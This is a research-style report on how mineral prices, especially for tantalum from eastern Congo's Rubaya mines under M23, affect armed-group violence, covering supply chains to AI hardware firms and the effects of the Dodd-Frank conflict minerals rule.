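| An armed group controlled the mine | +7* | +5 |
| An armed group guarded the mine | +6* | +5 |
| An armed group controlled the village | +4 | +12* |
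| An armed group guarded the village | +2 | +15* |

This is close to what the theory predicts. In 2000, the share of coltan areas that came under attack rose by 65 percentage points from the year before, compared with 25 points in gold areas. The response to the coltan price appeared mainly near airstrips, which makes sense because traders flew the ore out. The armed groups outlasted the boom, and armed control and taxation at coltan mines took three to six years to fall to levels similar to those elsewhere. Traders may have contributed to this delay, since many expected the price to recover and kept stockpiling.

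Several things could weaken these results. Villagers were recalling events up to two decades old, though an armed attack is presumably easier to remember than a price. When Sánchez de la Sierra repeated the analysis for all 116 possible ranges of years, the coltan effect at the mines was positive in only about 70 per cent of them. The two booms also came at different times. Units of the Congolese army, which ran many of the protection rackets in gold areas, were absent during the coltan boom, and excluding them weakens the gold result. So some of the contrast may reflect which forces were present in each period rather than which metal they were taxing. Even so, taxes on output were more common at coltan mines than at gold mines, and entry fees were less common, as the theory implies.

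He also wrongly attributes the boom to Sony's announcement of the PlayStation 2 and the crash to the console's failure. The PlayStation 2 became the best-selling console in history, and Nest thinks it played only a small part in the price rise. Jackson's figures also show prices still near their peak in early 2001, after the Christmas sales. This mistake does not undermine the results, which only require that the cause of the price rise lay outside Congo.

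### Were villagers better off?

The survey measured welfare through cattle purchases, weddings (which are expensive because the groom's family pays a bride price) and the number of people moving in. By this measure, a higher coltan price helped villages even when no armed group controlled them. Sánchez de la Sierra also compared villages with and without a stationary bandit, and found welfare 0.24 standard deviations higher under a Congolese militia and 0.32 higher under army units. He found no clear difference under groups from outside the area, such as the RCD. He counts M23, which now taxes Rubaya's coltan, among these outside groups.

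Militias may simply have chosen villages that were already doing well. To deal with this, he used a 2003 peace agreement under which the RCD and many militias left the villages they held, and compared those villages with ones that had no stationary bandit in 2002. The estimated benefit of a militia rose to 0.71 standard deviations, while the estimate for outside groups was still too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

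However, nearly all of the militias' 0.71 comes from people moving in. The effect on cattle purchases was almost zero, and the effect on weddings was too small to distinguish from chance. People may well have moved to militia villages for safety, which is a real benefit, but these results give little sign that households got richer. The index also leaves out deaths, rape and fear. Outside groups carried out 60 per cent of the 931 village attacks in the survey. Of their attacks, 58 per cent involved sexual violence and 61 per cent involved killing. The 2012 interviews also missed people who had died or fled for good.

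Driving out a stationary bandit can leave villagers worse off. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues found that when a military operation in eastern Congo stopped rebels from taxing villages, the rebels began plundering the same villagers instead. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Ends of the State*, by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, concluded that armed groups refrain from looting only when they expect to control a place for a long time. Economists have since used similar reasoning to explain the effects of Section 1502, the conflict minerals provision of the US Dodd-Frank Act.

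### Beyond the Kivus

Eastern Congo in 2000 was an extreme case, but *This mine is mine!* (Berman, Couttenier and colleagues, 2017) examines mineral prices and violence across the whole of Africa. It divides the continent into squares about 55 kilometres across and records the mines and violent events in each from 1997 to 2010. It covers 14 minerals and tests whether violence rose in a square when the world price of its main mineral rose, allowing for whatever else was happening in that country that year.

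In mining areas, a typical (one standard deviation) price rise increased the yearly chance of violence from 16.9 to 22.5 per cent. Berman and colleagues calculated that the long rise in mineral prices over the study period, driven largely by demand from China and India, could account for 14 to 24 per cent of the average level of violence across African countries. They also found that after a rebel group captured a mining area, it fought about three times as much as before, including in other parts of the country. This supports the idea that mineral money lets rebels fight bigger wars, whatever started them.

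Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used data from about 950 Colombian municipalities between 1988 and 2005 to test whether higher prices do more to provoke fighting or to keep potential recruits at work. Coffee takes a lot of labour, and when its price fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003, wages dropped and violence rose in the places that grew it. An early draft of the study put the increase at 4 per cent for guerrilla attacks and 7 per cent for paramilitary attacks. Oil employs few people, and a higher oil price brought more violence. Dube and Vargas found the same pattern as coffee for sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco, and the same pattern as oil for coal and gold, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Como impacta el precio de productos basicos en los conflictos sociales* (2015).

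Because earlier studies had reached conflicting results, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020) combined the best available ones in a meta-analysis, *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* They screened more than 3,300 records and kept 46 studies in which the price changes came from world markets and so were unlikely to result from the fighting. They could convert the estimates from 37 of these to a common scale, which measures how many standard deviations conflict changes when the price rises by one standard deviation.

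| Commodity | Average effect on conflict | Chance of a result this large if there were no effect | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm goods | −0.021 | Under 0.1% | 45 |
| Artisanal minerals | +0.004 | 2.7% | 16 |
| Industrially mined minerals | 0.000 | 90% | 4 |
| Oil and gas | +0.010 | 0.1% | 13 |
| All types, weighted equally | −0.001 | 62% | 88 |

The total in the last row includes ten estimates that mix several commodities.

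Even small effects like these can matter when prices change a lot. Blair and colleagues calculated that the farm-goods figure implies a 55 per cent fall in attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia when coffee prices nearly tripled in the 1990s. The effect for artisanal minerals is only a fifth as large and in the opposite direction, with higher prices increasing conflict. It may be small because two forces partly cancel out. Artisanal mining employs many people, which should discourage fighting, but armed groups can easily steal or tax what the miners dig. The evidence for artisanal minerals is also weaker than the table suggests. In a second model, which allows the true effect to differ between places, the chance figure rises from 2.7 to 7.1 per cent.

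### A slow rise instead of a spike

AI will probably move the tantalum price much less than the panic of 2000 did. If AI adds 3 per cent to world demand, and the elasticities of supply and demand are both 0.1, the price would rise by 15 per cent. Based on Sánchez de la Sierra's results, that rise would increase the yearly chance of an attack on a coltan area by about 3 percentage points, or between 1 and 4 allowing for statistical error. This is a rough guide at best, because it assumes that armed groups today would respond as they did during a regional war, and in proportion to the price.

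Steady demand may change what armed groups do more than how often they attack. A group that expects good prices for years has more reason to settle in an area and tax it, provided it feels secure. Gold is a better guide than coltan to the effects of steady demand, because its price climbed for years after 2006 and by 2012 had reached up to six times its earlier level. During that rise, armed groups introduced taxes on village food markets and set up offices to collect them. One militia, the NDC-R, controlled 108 villages by 2017. It ran a census, taxed 38,480 adults and held a monopoly on beer. Villagers under such a group might face fewer raids, but a government would find the group harder to dislodge.

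The speed of the boom and crash caused the rush out of farming and the ruin of small traders, so a gradual price rise should cause less of both. But growing AI demand does not guarantee a gradual rise. *Rubaya and the tantalum market*, published by the MMTA, a trade association for minor metals, reports that tantalum ore rose from a little over $100 a pound at the end of 2025 to $280 by late March 2026, its highest price since the 2000–01 bubble. It attributes the rise to the disaster at Rubaya and Chinese stockpiling, in a market that AI and electric vehicles had already helped to tighten. A slowdown in AI investment could bring the price down just as fast.

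The extra ore would also come from different places than in 2000. Australia then mined almost 60 per cent of the world's tantalum, and Australian companies could expand without funding armed groups. Today artisanal miners, many of them in central Africa, produce about 60 per cent, so more of any increase is likely to come from places where armed groups can tax it. One exception is the Pitinga mine in Brazil, which its Chinese owner is likely to expand before the end of the decade.

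Copper differs from coltan because rebels can't easily run or rob a large industrial mine. The average effect of zero for industrially mined minerals is consistent with this, but it rests on four estimates, which are too few to settle the question. Berman and colleagues found that the violence they traced to mining occurred mainly around foreign-owned mines. Among foreign companies, those that operated in the least corrupt countries or followed codes of corporate responsibility were associated with less violence.

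## Coltan from Rubaya under the M23 armed group

Rubaya supplies about 15 per cent of the world's tantalum. M23 makes money from the metal, and AI companies are among the buyers at the end of the supply chain. The boom of 2000, when the tantalum price rose sharply during an earlier war, is a precedent for how armed groups respond to higher prices.

### How M23 took the mines

Several Congolese armed groups entered Rubaya's mines during 2023, before M23 took the town, according to Global Witness. The head of the local miners' cooperative also led a militia. M23 seized the main roads around the town late in 2023. At the end of April 2024 it took the town and the mines and expelled the cooperative's leader.

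M23 then set up its own mining ministry. Diggers had to pay $25 a year for a permit and traders $250, and M23 arrested people who sold ore to anyone but its approved traders. It forced local people to widen the roads so that trucks could get through to Rwanda. It also doubled the diggers' wages, which persuaded most of them to stay. About 10,000 people worked at Rubaya in 2024, roughly as many as before. M23 behaved like the stationary bandit in Olson's theory, keeping rivals out and production going.

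After capturing Goma and Bukavu in early 2025, M23 looted hundreds of tonnes of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore from warehouses in South Kivu. By November it controlled nearly half of the province's coltan production, according to the *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025), by UN investigators who report to the Security Council. It had also seized Twangiza, an industrial gold mine, so large mines are not always safe from rebels.

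Diplomacy has not dislodged M23. Congo and Rwanda signed a peace agreement in Washington in June 2025, and Congo and M23 signed a declaration of principles in Doha the next month. A year later, UN experts found that all parties were violating the peace terms and committing abuses, according to Mcmakin's *UN experts report widespread peace deal violations in eastern Congo* (2026). Fighting was still going on in late October 2026, according to ABC News' *US imposes sanctions on Rwandan defense ministry over involvement in eastern Congo* (2026).

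### Deaths and abuses at the mines

Landslides have killed far more people at Rubaya than the documented murders have. *Amnesty alleges killings and torture at M23-controlled mines in eastern DR Congo* (Boechat, 2026) reports about 200 deaths in a January 2026 landslide and at least 200 in a March collapse. Mongabay's toll of 220 probably covers only one of these. If the workforce was still about 10,000, that is some 40 deaths per thousand workers in three months, although some of the dead may not have been miners. Artisanal pits also collapse in peacetime, so M23 did not necessarily cause these deaths, but it runs the site and independent inspectors have no access.

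Amnesty International interviewed 26 people about abuses at Rubaya and at Lomera, a gold mine in South Kivu, between January 2025 and March 2026. Witnesses and relatives described the killing of 18 miners, ten of them by beating, according to the press release in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). Sixteen people described torture or other ill-treatment. M23 fighters forced miners to dig, often keeping them underground for more than a week. One man said that when he named the person who had beaten his brother to death with a pickaxe, M23 jailed him and docked him two weeks' pay.

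Twenty-six interviews can establish that such abuses happened, but not how often. The accounts are also hard to reconcile with the doubled wages of 2024. M23 may have become harsher once it felt secure, or it may pay most diggers and coerce the rest. Neither M23 nor the Rwandan government answered Amnesty's request for comment.

No one has a good count of child labour at Rubaya. A source who works there gave Global Witness evidence, including photographs, of children at the sites. M23 also takes boys as soldiers. The UN experts describe round-ups of men and boys across M23's territory, and Human Rights Watch found that M23 sent some of its forced recruits to the front. The Congolese army and its allies have also committed looting, killings and sexual violence, so a change of control would not by itself make the miners safe.

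### What M23 earns

UN experts estimated that about 120 tonnes of coltan a month went from Rubaya to Rwanda between May and October 2024. They relied on people who had watched the convoys, which left twice a week with four or five vehicles. From this they calculated that M23 collected at least $800,000 a month.

The UN experts and a trader interviewed by Global Witness both said that traders pay $7 a kilo, but they seem to differ on who receives the money. The UN experts counted all of it as M23's, which on 120 tonnes a month comes to 120,000 × $7 = $840,000. The trader said that M23 takes $4 and the Rwandan government takes the other $3, which would give M23 120,000 × $4 = $480,000 a month. That split comes from a single interview, and M23's true income from the tax could be anywhere between the two totals.

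The head of the UN mission in Congo gave the Security Council a lower estimate of M23's income, about $300,000 a month, according to Reuters' *UN says Congo rebels generating $300,000 monthly in seized mining area* (2024). That figure covers a tax on production, while the $800,000 estimate also includes taxes on trade. The permits add only about $21,000 a month, from 10,000 diggers paying $25 a year.

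ITSCI, the tagging scheme, doubts that smuggling reached 120 tonnes a month, because eight months at that rate would come to 960 tonnes and its tagged tantalum exports from Rwanda grew by only 300 tonnes in 2024. Global Witness replies that smuggling was already heavy before M23 took the mines, so the earlier export figures already included much of this flow. Chinese customs data give the higher estimate some support. China's coltan imports from Rwanda rose by 715 tonnes in 2024, more than twice the increase in Rwanda's official exports to the whole world. A later UN estimate of at least 1,400 tonnes in M23's first year in control of the mines also works out at nearly 120 tonnes a month.

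Rwanda also gains from coltan, which has been its second-largest export earner, after gold, since 2023. *Violence for Sale* (Behalal, 2026), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, calls the ore Rwanda's "de facto reward".

M23's flat tax of $7 a kilo takes a smaller share of coltan's value when the price rises. Traders price coltan by the tantalum oxide it contains. At $100 a pound of oxide, roughly the price at the end of 2025, a kilo of ore that is 30 per cent oxide is worth about $66 on the world market. At $280, the price in late March 2026, it is worth about $185. The tax therefore falls from 11 per cent of the ore's value to 4 per cent. To keep taking 11 per cent, M23 would have to charge nearly $20 a kilo, which would bring in about $2.4 million a month on 120 tonnes a month.

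Global Witness does not report any such increase. But M23 also takes some payments in ore, which are worth more when the price rises. It chooses which traders may buy, so it can easily ask for more.

### From Rwanda to Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon

Global Witness interviewed more than 70 people and combined their accounts with customs records from January 2023 to September 2025. Its evidence is strongest for the stages of the supply chain near the mine and weaker for those closer to the data centre.

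| Step | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Rubaya to Rwandan exporters | Traders who say they sold the ore; undercover approaches to exporters | Direct testimony, which most exporters did not answer |
| Exporters to trading firms | Customs records | Documented, though the records are incomplete |
| Trading firms to smelters | Customs records, many for cargo leaving Dar es Salaam | Shipments documented, Rwandan origin sometimes inferred |
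| Smelters to capacitor makers | Shipments to Samsung and Panasonic subsidiaries; trade figures for Chinese provinces | Partly documented, partly inferred |
| Capacitor makers to AI companies | The companies' own lists of smelters in their supply chains | Inferred |

The evidence for one route from Rubaya to a smelter is incomplete and disputed. Five traders said they had sold Rubaya coltan to African Panther Resources, an exporter in Kigali. Traxys, a commodity trader based in Luxembourg, bought nearly all of that company's coltan until March 2025. In August and September 2024, Traxys shipped coltan through Dar es Salaam to the Chinese smelter Jiujiang Tanbre, but Global Witness says only that this cargo was "possibly" bought in Rwanda. Traxys denies that its coltan came from Congo. It says it traced the ore to particular Rwandan mines and stopped buying tantalum from Rwanda in May 2025.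 Jiujiang Tanbre also denies using conflict material.

Global Witness says that at least five of Rwanda's seven largest exporters bought coltan from Rubaya. Those five handled 46 per cent of recorded exports, according to figures reproduced in bne IntelliNews' *Conflict coltan from DRC entering global supply chains via Rwanda* (2026). They do not include the largest exporter, East Group Minerals, for which the evidence is only circumstantial. Traders said they had sold to four of the five. The evidence against the fifth, Sunrise Metal Company, is weaker and consists mainly of its offer to buy Rubaya coltan from a researcher posing as a smuggler and to help with the border crossing.

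Sunrise supplied Ningxia Orient, the Chinese smelter that Global Witness connects to Samsung and Panasonic and, less directly, to capacitor factories in the United States and Israel. An offer to buy smuggled ore is damning, but it doesn't prove that a given shipment contained any. In 2025, UN experts named another exporter, Boss Mining Solution, as a buyer of smuggled ore, according to *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says*. Miningmx's *UN names Rwandan firm in Congo mineral trafficking* reported that the company's owner denied buying coltan from Rubaya.

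The evidence is weakest for the final step, from the smelters to the AI companies. A smelter listed by Nvidia, Microsoft or Amazon may supply only a few of that company's products, and it buys ore from many countries. Global Witness does not claim that the companies knew.

### What the companies and Rwanda say

Amazon (2026) replied in July that it generally doesn't buy from mines or smelters, and that it was asking for further checks from suppliers who use the smelters in the report. Nvidia and Microsoft did not reply to Global Witness. Microsoft also did not reply to a second request, recorded in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *DRC/Rwanda*.

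Apple went further than Amazon and said it had told its suppliers to make sure their smelters stopped buying tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from Congo and Rwanda, because it feared that industry certification was no longer adequate. It did not explain how it checks compliance when smelters mix ore from different places, or why it had stopped publishing its list of smelters.

Several other companies relied on audits. Ericsson noted that the smelters had passed them, and Samsung said it had no concerns about Ningxia Orient because that smelter had passed. All eight smelters that handled most of Rwanda's coltan passed, so a pass is weak evidence about whether a smelter used ore from Rubaya. The body that runs the audits calls Global Witness's criticism unfounded and says that ore can sit in a warehouse for over a year, so some of it may have left the mine before M23 came.

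Rwanda denies supporting M23 or helping smugglers. Its spokesperson, Yolande Makolo, said that UN experts misrepresent its long-standing concern about Hutu rebel groups in Congo that threaten Tutsis. She also said that Rwanda, unlike eastern Congo, has a regulated mining sector, according to Mining Weekly's *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at unprecedented levels, UN says* (2025). The security concern may well be sincere, but it doesn't explain the ore arriving from Congo. The government has claimed that Rwanda produces 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore a year, but UN experts found that data from Rwanda's own statistics institute contradicted this. Global Witness also saw Rwandan officials recording coltan as it arrived from Congo.

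### Sanctions

In February 2025 the United States sanctioned James Kabarebe, a Rwandan minister, whom it accused of coordinating mineral exports for M23's benefit. In August it sanctioned a Congolese mining company, CDMC, and two Hong Kong trading firms, East Rise and Star Dragon. CDMC denies trading conflict minerals from Rubaya.

Trade data show that Tawotin, a Rwandan exporter that had sold its coltan to East Rise, then sent it to a different trading company. Tawotin says it changed buyers to comply, and it denies handling conflict ore in recent years. The sanctions seem to have displaced one buyer without stopping the trade. Rwanda's tantalum exports rose 9 per cent in 2025, according to official figures quoted by ITSCI.

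More sanctions followed in July 2026, when the United States sanctioned two Rwandan businessmen and four companies. Rwanda dismissed the accusations as politically motivated, according to *US Sanctions Target Rwandan Firms Over Congo Minerals* (2026). A UN Security Council committee that month sanctioned M23's political alliance, its leader Corneille Nangaa and its intelligence chief. An official of the movement objected that the measures target only one side and undermine peace efforts, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

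In October the United States sanctioned Rwanda's Ministry of Defence and Zigama, a savings institution that the US Treasury says handled payments for the Rwandan army and M23 (Human Rights Watch, *New US Sanctions Target Rwanda’s Abusive Role in Eastern Congo*, 2026). These sanctions could hurt more than the earlier ones because a ministry is harder to replace than a trading firm, but it is too early to tell.

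### Would AI demand make this worse?

The recent price jump is a poor test of Global Witness's argument that AI demand could give armed groups more reason to seize and tax mines, because much of the jump probably came from lost supply.

Tantalum prices do not seem to have moved dramatically in M23's first year and a half. The metal sold for more than $300 a kilo when Reuters journalists visited Rubaya in 2025, according to The Citizen's *Inside the mine that feeds the tech world and funds Congo’s rebels*. At the end of that year, ore sold for just over $100 a pound, or about $270 per kilo of the tantalum it contained, before refining costs. M23's takeover hardly cut supply, since the diggers kept working and the ore left through Rwanda instead.

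Then the ore price climbed to $280 a pound in the three months that included both disasters at Rubaya. Yicai Global reported a 158 per cent rise for the first half of 2026, which would put the June price at around $270, so nearly all of the rise had happened by the end of March. Lost supply and stockpiling fit that timing much better than AI demand does, because AI companies did not suddenly start using far more tantalum in January. AI had probably helped to tighten the market beforehand, though.

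The jump may even have cost M23 money at first. A mine that landslides have closed yields no tax, whatever its ore would fetch.

In the earlier example, AI alone adds 3 per cent to tantalum demand and raises the price by 15 per cent. Output then grows by 1.5 per cent. M23's gain depends almost entirely on how it sets the tax. These figures start from output of 120 tonnes a month, a tax of $7 a kilo and ore worth $66 a kilo.

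| What M23 does | Extra income per month |
|---|---|
| Leaves the tax at $7 a kilo | $13,000 |
| Raises the tax in line with the price | $140,000 |
| Takes the whole price rise for itself | $1.2 million |

The last row is an upper limit, because exporters in Kigali would want a share and diggers who got nothing might leave. Still, M23 controls the roads and decides who may buy, so it could probably take more than the amount in the middle row. Global Witness's argument is plausible on these numbers, but it depends on M23 raising its tax or other charges, and nobody has yet shown that M23 did so when the price went up.

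The argument is weaker as an explanation of why M23 took Rubaya. M23 had already fought one rebellion in 2012, and at first it showed little interest in minerals in the current war. It captured the mines almost two years before the price spike. The UN experts say its leaders want to govern an autonomous region in the east, and Radio Okapi's *RDC : l’ONU décrit l’AFC/M23 comme un mouvement politico-militaire aux ambitions politiques* (2026) describes a movement with its own administration and a long-term political project. Other analysts put competition for minerals at the centre of the war, and both views could be right about different years.

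So AI demand probably affects whether M23 gives mines back more than whether it seizes them. In the Doha talks, Congo expected M23 to withdraw, while M23 insisted on keeping its positions. Whenever the tantalum price rises, M23 and Rwanda stand to lose more by giving up Rubaya. Higher prices also make the mines more attractive to others. Congo has reportedly discussed them with the United States as a site for future investment.

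## Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act

The US Congress passed Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 to cut off the money that armed groups in eastern Congo make from minerals. It requires US-listed companies to investigate and publish where their tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold come from. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have to comply, which makes it the main US rule on conflict minerals in AI hardware.

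The law also made demand for eastern Congo's ore fall suddenly, roughly the reverse of an AI boom, because many buyers left the region rather than investigate their suppliers. Most studies found that violence then rose, even though one might expect lower demand to bring some peace if higher demand strengthens armed groups.

### What a company has to do

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, wrote the detailed rule in August 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the steps in its review *Conflict Minerals* (2024).

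1. The company checks whether it makes products that need any of the four metals, or pays another firm to make them. A server needs tantalum for its capacitors and tin for its solder, so a company that designs servers and has a factory in Taiwan build them must go on to the next step.
2. It makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by sending its suppliers a questionnaire. It needs to learn whether the metal may have come from Congo or one of nine neighbouring countries. If it has no reason to think so, or if the metal came from scrap, it files a short form that explains this and stops there.
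3. Otherwise it carries out supply-chain due diligence. It tries to trace the metal to its source and to find out whether the trade benefited armed groups, and it has to follow a recognised framework for doing so.
4. If it still has reason to believe that the metal may have come from the region, it files a longer conflict minerals report and posts it on its website.

A company could knowingly buy ore from a mine that a militia controls and still comply with the law, as long as it disclosed this in its report. Congress hoped that customers and investors would punish companies whose reports revealed bad suppliers.

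The courts then weakened this part of the law. The SEC had told companies to identify any products "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'" (DRC is the Democratic Republic of the Congo). An appeals court ruled that forcing companies to say this about their own products violated their right to free speech. In April 2014, SEC staff advised companies that they didn't have to label their products and needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free. GAO looked at a random sample of 100 reports from 2023 and found no company that had done so. Of all 1,017 companies that filed that year, seven submitted an audit.

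### What the reports reveal

GAO estimates that 94 per cent of the companies that filed in 2023 carried out due diligence on the source of their metal, and that 62 per cent of those still couldn't tell whether it came from Congo or a neighbouring country. These estimates could be off by up to ten percentage points.

Only 15 per cent of the companies that did due diligence said they could tell whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of them said the minerals had not. But IPIS reported in the same year that armed groups were present at 29 per cent of the mines it studied in eastern Congo, so someone was buying ore from those mines. Perhaps the companies best able to trace their minerals also have the suppliers least likely to benefit armed groups.

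A large manufacturer may deal with about 1,000 suppliers, many of them several steps away from any smelter. About 42 per cent of the companies that surveyed their suppliers said that some had not replied. Suppliers that do reply often list the smelters behind everything they sell, not just the parts the customer bought.

The law also doesn't cover companies that aren't listed on a US stock market, including most Chinese smelters. Some smelters have told their customers they see no need for an audit, because many of the companies that buy directly from them don't have to file.

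### Why buyers left

*More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) describes how Section 1502 led to a boycott, even though it did not ban companies from buying Congolese minerals. Tracing ore was slow, expensive and uncertain, while companies could stop buying from the region at little cost. Eastern Congo supplied a tiny share of the world's tin, tungsten and gold. Congo was a more important source of coltan, producing about 15 per cent of the world's supply, but buyers could still find enough elsewhere.

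Early in 2011, two electronics-industry coalitions announced that they had stopped buying from smelters that couldn't prove their ore did not fund conflict. The coalitions included Apple, HP, Dell, Microsoft and Nokia. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80 per cent of eastern Congo's tin, then stopped buying there. The SEC did not publish its final rule until a year and a half later.

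Official exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore fell sharply between 2010 and 2012. Satellite images show that forest clearance slowed around mines producing these ores but not around gold mines, so people were probably digging less, though smuggling could explain part of the fall in exports. Chinese buyers, who weren't subject to the law, kept buying at a large discount, and traders kept smuggling gold across the eastern border.

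Up to 16 per cent of Congo's population depended on artisanal mining. A Rwandan mining minister told Congress in 2015 that the law had produced an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one. Rwanda's exporters were also losing business, so he had an interest in saying this, but his description fits what the smelters did.

### Congo's own mining ban

Seven weeks after the law passed, Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, banned all artisanal mining in North Kivu, South Kivu and Maniema. The ban lasted from 9 September 2010 to 10 March 2011. Officially, it was a response to conflict minerals. Sara Geenen, a researcher cited by Stoop and colleagues, argues that the government also wanted to remove unlicensed diggers from land it had promised to industrial companies. In her account, control of some mines passed from rebels and disloyal army units to officers and politicians closer to Kabila.

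The ban makes it hard to isolate the effect of the American law. The three provinces contain 22 of the 27 territories (districts about the size of a US county) that Stoop and colleagues count as affected by Section 1502. If fighting increased there at the end of 2010, either the law or the ban could have caused it. GAO treats the ban as a reaction to the law and therefore as part of its effect. The SEC objected to this, and its objection is reasonable if Kabila would have closed the mines anyway.

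Two facts suggest that the ban doesn't fully explain the increase in violence. It lasted six months, whereas the studies find more violence over periods of two to twelve years. It also stopped gold mining too, while the foreign boycott mainly affected tin, tantalum and tungsten (the 3T). A lasting difference between gold areas and 3T areas is therefore more likely to come from the boycott, though armed groups that moved during the ban might never have moved back.

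### What happened to violence

The main studies compare the change in violence in the affected territories with the change elsewhere in eastern Congo. Suppose the chance of a battle in a given month rises from 12 to 18 per cent in affected territories and from 5 to 7 per cent in others. This method would attribute 4 points of the 6-point rise to the law and the other 2 to whatever was making the whole region more violent.

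| Study | Mines and years covered | Starting date | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim (2017) | 659 mines, 2004–2012 | July 2010 | More looting; battles moved towards gold areas |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2,282 mines, 2004–2015 | July 2010 | In areas with an average number of gold mines, battles up 44%, looting 51%, violence against civilians 28% |
| Bloem (2023) | To 2016 | July 2010 | Chance of conflict in Congo roughly doubled |
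| Baik and colleagues (2024) | 2010–2019 | 2014 | Less violence in 3T areas, more in gold areas |
| GAO, republished in 2026 | About 2,800 mines, 2004–2022 | July 2010 | Violence spread in gold areas; no clear effect in 3T areas |

Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim's *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* was the first of these studies, and most of the later ones build on its method. They explained their results with the theory of stationary bandits. An armed group that taxed a tin mine lost its income when the buyers left, so it had less reason to protect the miners and more reason to rob them. The group could instead try to take over a gold mine, which meant fighting whoever already held it. Gold was a good alternative because it is easy to smuggle and mostly ends up in jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, where the American law has little force.

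Their map of mines was incomplete, though. IPIS had collected it between 2008 and 2010, when its teams couldn't reach many of the remoter or more dangerous sites. Stoop and colleagues repeated the work with more than three times as many mines and three more years of data. In simplified form, they estimated:

*chance of conflict that month* = territory effect + month effect + *a* × law + *b* × law × (3T mines) + *c* × law × (gold mines) + other factors

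Here "law" is 1 in an affected territory from July 2010 onwards and 0 otherwise. The other factors include mineral prices, rainfall and recent fighting nearby. For battles, *c* was about 0.12 percentage points per gold mine. The average affected territory has 46.8 gold mines, so the estimated increase in its monthly chance of a battle is 46.8 × 0.12 = 5.6 percentage points. That is a 44 per cent increase over the 12.7 per cent chance before the law.

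So the 44 per cent is the extra risk associated with having gold mines, and territories with more of them fared worse. In the quarter of territories with the most gold mines, which had 128 on average, battles rose by 135 per cent and looting by 138 per cent.

Outside the gold areas, some of the damage seems to have faded. When Stoop and colleagues used Parker and Vadheim's mines and years, looting in the average affected territory had risen by 127 per cent. With the larger map and data up to 2015, they could no longer distinguish the overall rise from chance. Looting fell slightly in places with more 3T mines, although that result is weak.

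GAO summarises a different explanation from Jeffrey Bloem's *Good Intentions Gone Bad?*. Bloem found signs that employment at 3T mines fell, and suggests that men without work had more reason to join armed groups. This could well have happened alongside the move to gold. If it were the only cause, though, we would expect most of the extra violence near the 3T mines, where the jobs disappeared, but the lasting increase was in gold areas. Some of the unemployed miners may have gone to dig for gold and taken the tension with them.

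These findings suggest that violence doesn't simply rise and fall with demand. In 2000 a higher coltan price drew armed groups to the mines. After 2010 a fall in demand drove some of them out to loot or fight elsewhere, because they still had their guns and needed an income. A campaign to make AI companies avoid Congolese tantalum could have the same effect, particularly if it cut demand quickly.

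### One analysis, published twice

GAO's October 2024 report, the last evaluation the law required, found no evidence that the SEC rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It found no reliable change in violence across the affected territories as a whole. But in affected territories with an average number of gold mines, the chance of any violent event in a month was 69 per cent higher after the law, and the chance of a battle was 102 per cent higher.

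GAO also compared eight neighbouring countries with combinations of similar poor countries that the rule doesn't cover, and found no sign that the rule had an effect in the neighbouring countries up to 2015. It could not test the rule's effect on sexual violence, which the law also required it to monitor, because Congo's last national household survey on the subject was in 2014.

*The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*, an April 2026 working paper by Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, reaches the same conclusions about eastern Congo as GAO's report. It uses the same data and reports the same coefficients to three decimal places, and GAO lists all four researchers among the staff who worked on its report. The paper presents the same analysis, so it does not count as a second result.

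The other studies are not fully independent of one another either. Stoop and colleagues and GAO both adapted Parker and Vadheim's model and used their definition of the affected area. All three studies took their data on mines from IPIS and their data on violent events from ACLED, a database compiled largely from news reports and local monitors. A flaw in any of these shared choices would bias all three studies in the same direction.

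GAO checked the most obvious problem, that ACLED might simply have got better at recording violence. A new monitoring project supplied 6 per cent of ACLED's events in eastern Congo in 2017 and 38 per cent in 2018. When GAO removed the events that only this project had reported, the gold result barely changed. ACLED's figures also closely match what villagers remembered in Sánchez de la Sierra's survey for 2008 and 2009, but they omit some of the violence villagers remembered from 2010 and 2011, so the real increase after the law may have been larger than the recorded one.

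The finding of no effect near 3T mines is less certain. GAO grouped territories by how many 3T mines they had. Its table shows the law associated with less violence in the groups with the fewest and the most mines, but the accompanying text describes this as more violence. Rockmore and colleagues repeat the contradiction. If the table is right, some of GAO's evidence favours Baik and colleagues' finding that violence fell in 3T areas.

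### Starting in 2010 or in 2014

*The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, by Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, reached its more favourable result by comparing the periods before and after companies began to file reports in 2014. Its data begin in 2010, so the earlier period is the time of the boycott.

Two studies can calculate correctly and still reach opposite conclusions if they start from different years. In an invented example, a territory sees violence in 10 per cent of months before the law, 16 per cent during the boycott and 13 per cent after 2014. A study that measures change from 2014 finds that violence fell by 3 percentage points. One that measures change from 2010 finds that violence rose, because both later periods were more violent than the first.

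Rockmore and colleagues argue for 2010 because companies and the Congolese government reacted as soon as the law passed. Their graphs show violence in the affected territories rising relative to other territories after July 2010, with no jump in 2014. GAO excluded Baik and colleagues' overall estimate, that conflict fell, from its evidence because the estimate uses no data from before the law and doesn't separate Congo from its neighbours.

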